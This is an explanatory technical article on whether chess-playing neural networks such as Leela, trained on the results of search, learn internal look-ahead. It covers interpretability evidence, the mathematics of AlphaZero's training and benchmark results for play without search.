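# Whether policy networks trained on search outputs learn to look ahead

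## Search, look-ahead and networks that answer in one pass

Chess programs have traditionally chosen moves by search, which means trying out possible moves and the replies to them, then comparing the resulting positions. Over the past decade, researchers have combined search with neural networks, which are functions with millions of numbers that are adjusted during training until the outputs come close to a set of examples. In several of these systems, the examples are the results of searches. A network trained this way can play without a search program, choosing each move in a single pass through the network, and the best of these networks play at around grandmaster level. Researchers disagree about how they do it. Such a network may have learned to work out future moves within that pass, or it may only have learned which moves tend to be good in positions with certain features.

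### A knight sacrifice

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the question with a puzzle. Chess players name squares by column, a to h, and row, 1 to 8. White is to move, and Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7. The only winning move puts White's knight on g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with the pawn. The capture moves the pawn off the h column, so White's rook can go from d4 to h4 and give checkmate. In this literature, a "move" usually means one turn by one player (strictly a half-move, or ply), so the knight's move is the 1st, the pawn's capture the 2nd and the rook's checkmate the 3rd.

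A program could find the knight move by searching. It lists White's legal moves, then Black's replies to each, then White's next moves, forming a tree of positions. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and carries the scores back to the start, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. With thirty legal moves at every turn, looking three moves ahead means considering 27,000 sequences, so practical programs search mainly the promising branches.

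A player could also choose to move the knight to g6 by following a single line, without looking at any other first move. If the knight goes to g6, the pawn has to take it, and the rook then mates on h4.

The player could instead recognise the position. Jenner announced the paper in a post of the same title, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, where a commenter described the pattern: the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h column. The knight move is often right in such positions, so someone who has seen enough of them can play it without picturing the rook on h4.

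The recogniser uses a heuristic, a rule that judges a move using only features of the current position. Look-ahead is computation in which representations of future moves help to decide the current one. Search is look-ahead that compares several lines of play and chooses among them. Jenner's post gives an example of look-ahead that arguably falls short of search, in which a network might follow one promising line and, if it turns out badly, fall back on a move that looks safe by a rule of thumb. The network would then have used a future move without comparing lines of play.

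The line between heuristics and look-ahead is less clear than these definitions suggest. The commenter's pattern fails if a black bishop on d2 can block the check by moving to h6, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. Given enough examples, a network could learn these exceptions too. It would then hold information about h4, the square of a move two turns away, without working through the moves, and erasing that information would spoil its answer. The commenter concluded that disrupting information about such squares cannot, even in principle, distinguish look-ahead from the recognition of multi-move patterns. The two would differ in unfamiliar positions. If no piece had ever blocked this mate in the training games, a network that worked through the moves would still find the bishop's block, while one that relied on the pattern would miss it.

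Jenner replied that he saw a spectrum of generality. A learned rule might cover only these exact squares, any rook mate along the h column, any rook mate, any blocked attack, and so on up to a fully general procedure. He guessed that Leela, the network in his experiments, sits somewhere in the middle. That seems the more useful way to think about mechanisms, but it means that "look-ahead" as defined above is weaker than what a chess player means by calculation, and that an elaborate enough pattern, one that encodes where the rook will have to go, may partly qualify.

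### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who ask whether a chess network "plans" may have any of these claims in mind:

1. The network's moves match those of the search that supplied its training examples.
2. The network represents future moves and uses them in choosing the present one.
3. The network compares several lines of play.

Evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next. A network that plays the knight to g6 has matched the search, but a player who took any of the routes above would also match it, as would an enormous table containing this position. Strong play is still some evidence of look-ahead. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner pointed out that humans and hand-written programs of similar strength have to think about future moves rather than rely on intuition alone. This is a reason to look inside the network,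 but it doesn't establish that the network looks ahead, since a network can train on far more positions than any human sees.

The claim that a network looks ahead needs evidence both that the network represents possible future moves and that it uses them to choose its current move. A network may represent the fact that a rook could land on h4 as a by-product of some other computation, without using that fact to choose its move.

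Evidence that a network looks ahead also does not show that it compares alternative moves. Jenner described to Filan two procedures that his experiments do not distinguish. One starts from a desirable future move, such as the mate, and works back to the moves that prepare it. The other takes several candidate first moves, works out a good follow-up to each, and evaluates the candidates by their follow-ups. Both involve future moves, but only the second is search, and Jenner and colleagues list among their limitations that they did not test for it. Filan suggested a possible test using a position with two routes to mate, one by the knight and one by the rook, in which the network prefers the knight. Researchers could interfere with the network's representation of the knight's later move and see whether it switches to the rook.

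### The players

A policy network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. A value network takes a position and estimates the result of the game. Many systems combine the two in one network with two outputs. The policy output can be split among several moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes a position in which White can give mate at once with the queen. The policy network gave that move 28.8%, a pawn capture with check 35.8% and another queen capture 26.1%, which left about 9% for all other moves. Playing without search means taking the move with the highest probability, which here is the pawn capture.

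AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, using a network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search (a search that mainly explores the moves that look best so far). Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero that has since adopted newer network designs. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) calls it the strongest neural chess engine available. Leela's usual rival is Stockfish, whose search relies on a small network to evaluate positions (*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, 2026). In 2024, DeepMind researchers trained large networks on Stockfish's evaluations to play without search.

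The name "Leela" refers to both the engine and the network inside it. When the full engine plays, a separate search program calls the network repeatedly on different positions. This external search doesn't show what happens within a single call, so experiments on internal look-ahead switch it off and study the network alone.

### Inside one forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. The position goes in as numbers, passes through a fixed sequence of layers, and comes out as move probabilities. Each layer computes new internal numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's activations. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has about 109 million adjustable parameters and 15 layers, and it applies the same 15 layers to every position, whether it holds a mate in one or a long endgame. The network can't try a move on a board and take it back,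 so any look-ahead has to happen in the activations.

The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate set of activations for each. Leela does the same with the 64 squares of the board. The input records which piece stands on each square, and every layer has separate activations for each square, so researchers can ask what the network stores "on h4" after layer 10. In a network without this layout, they would first have to find where the information about each square was stored.

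Information passes between squares through attention. Each layer of Leela's network has 24 attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. Each weight sets how much information flows from one square to the other. Over all its layers and heads, the network computes about 1.5 million such weights in one pass. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) shows an example from a closely related network, in which the receiving square is c1, where White has a rook. One part of the attention computation favours important pieces, another favours squares that a rook could reach from c1, and their sum points to a black knight on c5 that cannot safely move away.

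At the end, the network scores each move from the activations of just two squares, the source square where the piece starts and the target square where it lands. It then turns the scores of the legal moves into probabilities. Because the score of the present move depends on its source and target squares, Jenner and colleagues suspected that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve. In the puzzle above, the square to examine is h4.

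### Puzzles, ratings and log odds

Most of the experiments use puzzles that Lichess, an online chess platform, generates automatically from games between human players. Each puzzle has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, the sequence of best moves for both sides. In the example, this is knight to g6, pawn takes on g6, rook to h4. Puzzles are useful here because the researcher knows beforehand which future move to look for. Jenner and colleagues also kept only puzzles where the opponent has a fairly obvious reply, because if Black had two good replies, the 3rd move would depend on which one Black chose, and there would be no single move to find. Puzzle positions are unusually sharp, and Jenner and colleagues say they do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Even strong humans handle many positions by general judgement.

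Elo points measure playing strength. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average, 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, or roughly 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 gives 0.64. Monroe and colleagues say human ratings range from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest, and note that a new release of a major engine rarely gains more than 50 points over the last. Ratings are meaningful only within the group of players that produced them. For example, a version of Leela's policy network reached over 2600 on Lichess, but Jenner guessed that its strength was nearer 2400 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, and said this was tricky to estimate.

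Researchers measure the effect of tampering with a network as a change in log odds. For a move with probability *p*, the log odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A fall of 1.88 divides the odds by about 6.5, which takes a move from 50% to 13%, from 90% to 58%, or from 99% to 94%. Because these three drops are the same size in log odds, researchers can average effects over positions in which the network started out more or less confident.

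### Patching, ablation and probing

Activation patching needs two versions of a position. In the puzzle, Jenner and colleagues altered the square h6, which lies between the rook's destination and the black king, so that the knight sacrifice was no longer best. They ran the network on both versions, then ran it on the original again, replacing the activations at one location, such as h4 in a middle layer, with those from the altered version. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, the replaced activations held information that differed between the two boards and that the network needed.

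Patching does not show what the information was. It can also miss effects that are spread across many components, as Cruz (2025) warns in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The result also depends heavily on the altered position. If that position differs crudely from the original, almost every activation will differ too, and the result will not isolate anything specific. Jenner and colleagues therefore searched for small changes to the position that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected that of a much weaker network, on the theory that both networks would share simple heuristics.

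Ablation sets some internal quantity to zero, such as the single attention weight that lets information flow from h4 to g6, and measures what changes. A large drop in performance shows that the network's answer depended on that quantity. This is weak evidence by itself, because damage almost anywhere may hurt a network, so the drop has to be compared with the effect of equally large ablations elsewhere. Jenner told Filan about an attempt that failed this test. Removing the apparent representation of a future move often hurt performance, but arbitrary changes of the same size hurt it about as much.

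A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a given fact, such as the target square of the third move, from the network's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in an easily extracted form, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also be computing the fact itself, so the usual check is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random parameters. If it is nearly as accurate on that copy, training the network contributed little to the probe's accuracy.

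Jenner told Filan that a probe for future moves is obviously about future moves but shows only a correlation. Interventions give stronger evidence of cause, but researchers still have to argue that they disturbed a representation of a future move, and that there isn't a more ordinary reason why a square like h4 mattered.

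## How a network is trained on the results of search

AlphaZero played games against itself, searching before every move, then trained its network on those games to predict which moves the searches had favoured and who had won. It repeated these two steps throughout training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a run of 44 million chess games that started from random play, with only the rules provided. Leela's developers use the same method, so the details of AlphaZero's search determine what a network like Leela's has been rewarded for.

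### From 800 simulations to one training example

During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. A simulation is one pass from the current position, called the root, down to the edge of the search tree and back up. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the steps of a simulation for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

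The first step is selection. At each position *s* on the way down, the program takes the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

Researchers call this rule PUCT, for "predictor plus upper confidence bounds for trees". *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of earlier simulations that took move *a* from *s*, and the sum over all legal moves *b* counts every simulation that continued from *s*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average evaluation from the simulations that took *a*, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and starts at 0. *P*(*s*, *a*) is the prior, the probability that the policy network gives the move. The constant *c* sets how much the program explores. The second term is large for moves with a high prior and few visits and shrinks as a move collects visits, so the search depends mainly on the prior at first and on the average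 evaluations later.

In the next step, expansion, the program adds the first position on its path that isn't already in the tree. It evaluates that position by running the network once. The policy output supplies priors for the moves from there, and the value output estimates the result. If the game is already over, the program uses the actual result instead. In the last step, backup, the program retraces its path, adds one visit to each move's count and updates the move's average.

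The kind of search Stockfish uses passes the value of best play up the tree, along with the largest evaluation errors. AlphaZero averages evaluations instead, so these errors partly cancel. Silver and colleagues offer this as a reason why AlphaZero's search works well with a neural network.

After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts *N*(*a*) at the root into probabilities π(*a*), proportional to *N*(*a*)^(1/τ). The "temperature" τ controls how strongly the most visited move dominates, and at τ = 1 the probabilities are shares of the visits. These shares are the search target. A training example contains the position, the shares and the final result of the game, but not the replies and continuations that the search examined.

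### A sacrifice with a 5% prior

The knight sacrifice on g6 can illustrate the arithmetic if White has only three moves to choose from. Suppose the network assigns prior probabilities of 70% to a capture, 25% to a quiet move and 5% to the sacrifice. Suppose also that the capture and the quiet move always evaluate to 0.1, a slight edge for White, that *c* = 1, and that ties go to the move with the higher prior.

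After 29 simulations, the capture has 22 visits, the quiet move 7 and the sacrifice none. Their PUCT scores are 0.264, 0.268 and 0.269, so the 30th simulation tries the sacrifice. White's knight is now on g6, where Black's pawn can take it, and the value network returns 0. The search goes back to the other moves until the 73rd simulation, which adds Black's forced capture on g6 to the tree and again returns 0. The 126th simulation goes one move deeper. If the policy network rates the rook move highest now that the h column is open, this simulation reaches checkmate and returns +1. The sacrifice's average then rises well above any score the other two moves can reach, and all the remaining simulations go to it.

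| Move | Network's prior | Visits | Search target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 70% | 91 | 11.4% |
| Quiet move | 25% | 32 | 4.0% |
| Knight to g6 | 5% | 677 | 84.6% |

The network now trains on this example. AlphaZero's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *k*‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared difference between the game's result *z* and the network's estimate *v*. The second is the cross-entropy between the search target π and the network's probabilities *p*, which is smallest when *p* equals π. The third penalizes large parameters θ, and *k* sets how strongly.

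In the example the cross-entropy starts at 2.63, and the sacrifice contributes 2.54 of that because the network gave it 5% when the target was 85%. The lowest value the cross-entropy can reach is 0.52. The network computes its probabilities from a score for each move, and the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each score is *p* − π. Training therefore pushes the sacrifice's score up in proportion to 0.80, and the other two down in proportion to 0.59 and 0.21. If training could adjust these three scores directly, one step of size 1 would raise the sacrifice from 5% to 16%. But it adjusts parameters that every other position shares, in small steps averaged over batches of 4,096 positions. A change that helps here will also shift the network's moves in similar positions, and which positions count as similar depends on what the network computes.

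The loss depends on the network's outputs and, through the last term, on the size of its parameters. Two networks that give the sacrifice 85% have the same cross-entropy, even if one computed the line to the rook's checkmate and the other recognised the shape of the attack. The target doesn't include h4, the rook, or Black's capture. If a network trained this way represents the rook's arrival on h4, that representation developed because it helped to predict the first move. This makes such a finding more interesting than if the training labels had included the whole line.

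### Why the search makes a good teacher

This training only makes sense if the search chooses better moves than the network that guides it. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, state the condition precisely. Let *q*(*a*) be the true value of each move. A procedure improves on a policy π if the expected value of the move it chooses is at least Σ π(*a*) *q*(*a*), the average value of a move drawn from π. (Here π is the network's own policy.)

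A search with too few simulations can do worse than the network alone. In one example, three moves have values 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Choosing moves with those probabilities scores 0.2 on average. A search that uses its two simulations on the two most likely moves and picks the better one scores 0, because it never tries the move worth 1. AlphaZero can fail in a similar way if its search leaves some moves at the root unvisited.

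The same thing can happen in the chess example. If the sacrifice's prior were 0.4%, none of the 800 simulations would visit it. Its target would be zero, and training would lower its probability further. To guard against this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root, so that any move may be tried. Danihelka and colleagues point out that the noise doesn't guarantee an improvement either.

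Their remedy uses random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. The program adds one to the logarithm of each move's probability and examines only the moves with the highest totals. Taking the highest total at this point would be equivalent to drawing a move at random from the network's policy. Instead, the program evaluates these moves, adds to each total a term that rises with the move's value, and then takes the highest. The extra term can only switch the choice to a move at least as good as the random draw, so the expected value can't fall below the policy's, provided the evaluations are correct. Danihelka and colleagues found large gains over earlier methods when the search had few simulations, and say that AlphaZero's original search works well when it has many. Chess training usually has enough, with hundreds of simulations for about thirty legal moves, though the search may still miss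 a brilliant move with a tiny prior.

*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, by Grill and colleagues (2020), explains what the visit shares amount to. They approximate the distribution *y* that maximises

Σ *q*(*a*) *y*(*a*) − λ · KL(*P*, *y*),

where *q*(*a*) is now the search's estimate of a move's value. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when *y* equals the prior *P* and grows as they separate. The search target is thus a compromise between playing the moves that the search values most and staying close to what the network already preferred. The weight λ equals *c*√*N*/(*A* + *N*) after *N* simulations with *A* legal moves. In the three-move example it falls from 0.18 after 25 simulations to 0.035 after 800, so the prior matters less and less as the search goes on.

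The exact solution is *y*(*a*) = λ*P*(*a*)/(α − *q*(*a*)), with α chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. Using the values at the end of the example search, it gives the sacrifice a probability of 96%, compared with 85% from the visit shares. The difference comes from the 123 simulations that went to the other two moves before the search found the mate. Grill and colleagues list this lag as one drawback of visit shares. Their variant of AlphaZero, which used the exact solution instead, outperformed the original on Atari games and continuous control tasks.

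### Learning from a search that keeps improving

Anthony, Tian and Barber developed the same training loop independently of DeepMind and named it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). The network, called the apprentice, learns to imitate the search, called the expert. The search then uses the network as a guide, and the stronger search supplies new training examples. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the search in such a loop as a multi-step policy improvement, as opposed to a greedy one that looks only one step ahead.

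Anthony and colleagues trained networks to play Hex, in which two players place stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. They began with a Monte Carlo tree search that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move. One network learned to predict only the move that the search chose, and another learned to predict the share of visits that the search gave each move. Their error rates in predicting the chosen move were similar, at 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to how the two kinds of training penalise mistakes. When two moves are about equally good, the search splits its visits between them, so a network trained on shares is penalised only lightly for confusing them, and its training concentrates on decisions that matter.

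With more data, the network trained on shares won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, which makes them roughly equal in strength. The network did no search of its own, although the search it matched was fairly weak because it judged positions by random play. A search guided by the network beat the plain search in 97% of games. By comparison, a plain search with twice as many simulations, which takes about as long because the network halved the search's speed, won only 56% against the original. As the loop continued, later apprentices comfortably beat the experts from earlier in training.

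The chess example shows how such gains build on one another. When a search starts at White's previous turn, two moves before the puzzle, the puzzle position is one of hundreds in the tree. With the original prior, the search must visit that position 126 times before it finds the mate. Once the network's prior matches the target in the table, three visits are enough. Once the value output has also learned that positions like this one are won, the search gets a value near +1 as soon as it reaches the position. It can then use the saved simulations on other lines and discover the moves that lead up to the sacrifice, which the next network learns.

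In an idealised case, where each search looks four moves ahead and each network learns everything the searches found, ten rounds of training could give a network information from forty moves ahead. No network would need to look ahead itself. Endgame tablebases work like this. Programmers build them backwards from finished games, until they hold the best move for every position with six pieces or fewer. A program that looks up a position gets a perfect move in one step, even if the mate is dozens of moves away. The search has been *amortized*, meaning that it was done once in advance so that later answers take little computation.

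The strongest reason not to infer look-ahead from strong play is that a network's choice may reflect search far deeper than any the network could do itself. But a chess network differs from a tablebase, which stores a separate answer for every position. The network has nowhere near enough parameters to do that, so it has to compress the answers into rules that also work in new positions. Those rules might concern patterns such as an exposed king on h8. They might also include a procedure for following forced moves, which would cover a great many sharp positions and so reduce the loss where simple patterns fail. Training rewards either kind of rule to the extent that it predicts the search's choice.

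### How Leela's network was trained

Jenner and colleagues experimented on T82, a network with 768 activations per square. Sandmann and colleagues report that its training games came from self-play, in which a search guided by a Leela network chose each move. The policy output learned to match each move's share of the visits at the root, with cross-entropy as the loss, and the value output learned to predict the results of the games.

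*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives a fuller account of training for later networks in the same line. Monroe and Chalmers trained these networks by supervised learning, fitting them to a fixed set of labelled examples, instead of running the loop again. The examples came from self-play games in an older run, which used a network of about 100 million parameters and searched 600 positions per move. Early experiments showed no loss of quality from this. Monroe and Chalmers call T82, the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, an older iteration of their models, so it probably learned from an earlier network's searches in much the same way, but they describe the training of only the later networks.

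In both arrangements, the network learns to predict the outcome of a search that has already finished, so the two differ less for the question of look-ahead than they may seem to. Even in a running AlphaZero loop, earlier versions of the network guided the searches that produced the stored examples. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, drew its training positions from the most recent 500,000 games.

Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network, with 243 million parameters, on 500 million games of roughly 200 positions each. That is about 100 billion positions, or some 400 per parameter. They saw no sign of overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples and does worse on new ones. Such networks are therefore unlikely to rely on simple memorisation, but this is not evidence that they look ahead rather than use a large stock of general heuristics.

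Their networks were also trained on a mix of auxiliary targets, quantities to predict besides the policy and value, and this could matter more. If one of those targets concerned a later move, such as the opponent's reply, training would directly reward representing future moves. The argument that the training labels never include the rook on h4 holds for AlphaZero's two targets, but would need checking for any network with more.

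### What fifteen layers allow

A network that matches the result of an 800-simulation search can't be running that search internally, because each simulation depends on the visit counts and averages left by the earlier ones. In the example, the search could not have chosen the sacrifice for its 126th simulation without the results of the previous 125. AlphaGo Zero's program evaluated positions in parallel batches of eight, but at that rate 800 simulations still take 100 rounds, each with a full run of the network. Leela's network runs only once, through 15 layers, so it has at most 15 rounds of attention.

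The network could have enough layers to follow a short line, such as the three-move sacrifice. If following each move took three layers, which is only a guess for illustration, 15 layers would be enough for five moves. The network could also follow several lines at once, because every layer works on all 64 squares and runs its 24 heads in parallel. A tree of 800 positions can also be shallow. With thirty legal moves at every turn, the complete tree to a depth of two moves has 931 positions, counting the root. A sufficiently wide parallel machine could process all the positions at one depth together, so the number of layers it needed would grow with the length of the lines, not with their number.

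Width also limits how many positions the network can hold at once. T82 has 64 × 768 = 49,152 activations between layers, fewer than the 51,200 numbers needed to write out 800 complete boards at one number per square. This isn't an exact ceiling, because a network could save space by storing only what changes along each line, but it suggests a few compressed lines rather than a tree of full positions. Because its layers have separate parameters, a network of this kind has to learn how to take a step in each layer where it takes one, whereas a search program applies the same code to the first move and the tenth.

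Ladders in Go may illustrate the difficulty with long lines. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones with a series of forced moves that can cross the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders early, but Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training. The smaller of its two networks had 39 layers in its main stack, each combining information only from neighbouring points, so reading a long ladder step by step would be hard for it. This evidence is only suggestive, because it concerns the whole program with its search running.

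Complexity theory offers more general limits on what a network can do as a problem grows. When a network with a fixed number of layers is applied to chess on an *n* × *n* board, attention compares each of the *n*² squares with every other. That makes *n*⁴ pairs, so the work in one pass grows only as a power of *n*. Perfect play requires time that grows exponentially in the worst case, according to a well-known result from the early 1980s. No single network of this kind could therefore play perfectly on boards of every size.

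Transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using gates that count their inputs. Most theorists believe this class excludes inherently sequential tasks, such as computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, where gates depend on the outputs of earlier gates.

Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, make a related argument about planning, where a program must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They consider policies, including neural networks, that choose each action quickly and never backtrack. Such a policy determines in polynomial time whether a task has a solution, so it can't solve every solvable task in an NP-hard class unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose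 solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. They propose letting a policy mark the decisions where it needs a search and make the rest without one.

Theorems about growing boards do not determine what a network can do on the ordinary 8 × 8 board. That board has a finite number of positions, so a large enough table could give the perfect move for each of them in one step. For a network with 109 million parameters, the practical limits are how much it can store, how well its rules apply to new positions, and how many steps that depend on one another fit in 15 layers. The theorems are also about perfect play in the worst case, and a network can fall far short of that and still play at grandmaster level. A three-move combination is short enough to fit within the network's depth.

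## How well the networks play when no search is run

If a network had learned everything in the searches it was trained on, it would play just as well without search. In an early measurement in Go, Silver and colleagues' 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero reported an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for its network alone. The network's rating was close to the 3,144 they reported for AlphaGo Fan, which had used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. One pass through the network was therefore enough for roughly professional-level Go. But the 2,130-point gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, so most of the program's strength still came from search.

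In chess, the gap is much smaller, and researchers have measured it for several networks.

### ChessBench

DeepMind's main study of the question is *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024). They wanted to know how much of Stockfish's search a network could absorb through supervised learning. They downloaded 10 million human games played on Lichess in February 2023, extracted the positions and removed duplicates, which left about 530 million. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each position and another 50 milliseconds on each legal move in it. This produced 15.3 billion move values and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. All the training labels in the resulting dataset, called ChessBench, came from Stockfish.

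Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted a score *c* to a win percentage with the formula 100/(1 + exp(−0.00368208*c*)), which gives 59% for an advantage of one pawn and 75% for three. They counted every forced mate as 100%, whatever its length. They then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained networks to predict the right bin.

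They compared three training targets, each with its own way of choosing a move:

- An action-value network takes a position and a move, and predicts the win percentage after that move. To play, a program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected percentage.
- A state-value network takes only a position. The program makes each legal move in turn, runs the network on the resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off.
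- A behavioural-cloning network takes a position and predicts which move Stockfish rated highest. The program runs it once and plays the legal move with the highest probability.

The main networks predicted action values and had 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. The largest had 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues entered them in a tournament with AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish, in which each pair of players played 400 games. They also tested every player on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the player found every move of the solution. The ratings below are relative to the 270-million-parameter network, which they fixed at 2299, its Lichess rating against other programs.

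| Player | Network runs per move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy output | 1 | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value output | 1 per legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | about 400 | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy output | 1 | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value output | 1 per legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | about 400 | 2858 | 99.6% |
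| 9M transformer | 1 per legal move | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136M transformer | 1 per legal move | 2259 | 94.5% |
| 270M transformer | 1 per legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | own search | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | own search | 2935 | 100.0% |

With 400 simulations, AlphaZero gains 693 Elo points over its policy output and Leela gains 566. Leela's policy output would be expected to score about 4% against Leela with search. It also fails 11.4% of puzzles, while Leela with search fails 0.4%. The 270M transformer is 412 Elo points below the Stockfish it was trained to imitate, for an expected score of about 8.5% against it. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a network of this size can approximate Stockfish well but not yet perfectly.

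The two columns of results measure different skills. The 270M transformer solves almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search but is 171 points weaker in games. In games it is about level with Leela's policy output, which fails two and a half times as many puzzles. A puzzle always contains a winning tactic, while most positions in a game do not, so a player can be good at puzzles and mediocre in games, or the reverse.

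### Do more layers or a deeper teacher help?

Ruoss and colleagues reasoned that if transformers learn to carry out a search step by step across their layers, deeper networks should be able to search further. They tested this by training small networks of different depths on a million games. All the networks had about 9 million parameters, so the deeper ones had to be narrower.

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
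|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

Ruoss and colleagues say that performance rises with depth and levels off at around 16 layers, but the evidence for a rise is weaker than that suggests. With 1,000 puzzles, each percentage has a standard error of at least one point, so the puzzle results for 8, 16 and 32 layers can't be told apart. The improvement from 4 layers to 8 is far too large to be chance in the choice of puzzles. But the 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one on both measures, which the step-by-step theory doesn't predict and Ruoss and colleagues don't explain. One of the training runs may have gone badly, and several runs at each depth would have shown whether it did. Even a smooth rise with depth would be ambiguous evidence of look-ahead, because extra layers also help a network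 to recognise complicated patterns built from simpler ones.

Another experiment varied how long Stockfish spent on each label. Small networks trained on labels from 50, 100, 200 and 500 milliseconds of search solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of the puzzles. Giving Stockfish ten times as long made no visible difference. The limit at this size seems to be the network's capacity, though 50 milliseconds may already be enough to label most positions correctly.

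The choice of training target seemed to matter more, though part of the difference probably came from unequal amounts of data. With a million games, the action-value network solved 83.3% of puzzles, the state-value network 77.5% and the behavioural-cloning network 65.7%. Each position supplies about thirty move values but only one state value or best move, so the action-value network had about thirty times as much data. In this comparison, the action-value player led the state-value player by 235 points. When Ruoss and colleagues instead trained each network on 40 million examples, the two players were about equal, at 252 and 264 points above behavioural cloning.

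Behavioural cloning remained well behind. Ruoss and colleagues suspect this is because its labels record only the best move, not how good the others were. That fits with the Hex experiments of Anthony and colleagues, although the benefit of richer labels there was much smaller. The gap may also arise because the two stronger players run the network on every legal move and compare the results, while the behavioural-cloning player runs it once. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

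### Whether this is play without search

The first version of the DeepMind paper described "grandmaster-level chess without search", and critics objected to both "grandmaster-level" and "without search". Goldberg (2024), in *Grand-master Level Chess without Search*, pointed out that although the system doesn't search while playing, its training relied on a great deal of search. He estimated that Stockfish can examine about 250,000 positions in 50 milliseconds. He thought many readers had wrongly concluded that the network learned chess by watching games, when it had learned from a superhuman expert's evaluation of every legal move. This is a fair correction to how people read the paper, but it doesn't count against the result, since Ruoss and colleagues had set out to test whether a network could learn those evaluations.

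The phrase "no search is run" does not quite fit the state-value player, which examines every position it can reach in one move and picks the best. This is an external search, one move deep. Monroe and Chalmers, who tested Leela's networks in the same way, describe it as emulating a search of depth 1. The action-value player is a borderline case. The program never makes the move on a board, so the network has to infer the move's effect, but the program still compares all the legal moves before choosing.

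In the DeepMind tournament, choosing moves by the value output instead of the policy output adds 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela, and it cuts Leela's puzzle failures from 11.4% to 4.1%. Monroe and Chalmers found a gain of only 38 points for their largest network. The two outputs learn from different targets, so some of the gain may not come from looking one move ahead. The policy results, which are lower, are the better measure of what a single forward pass can do.

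Stockfish also chose some of the moves in some games. Because every forced mate has the same label, 100%, the network can't distinguish a quick mate from a slow one. In one game against a human, the 9M transformer could have forced mate in three by moving its knight to h6, but it moved the knight to d6, which forced mate in five. A network like this may switch between winning plans and never finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore added a rule that if the network gives all of its top five moves more than 99%, and Stockfish's evaluation agrees, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest.

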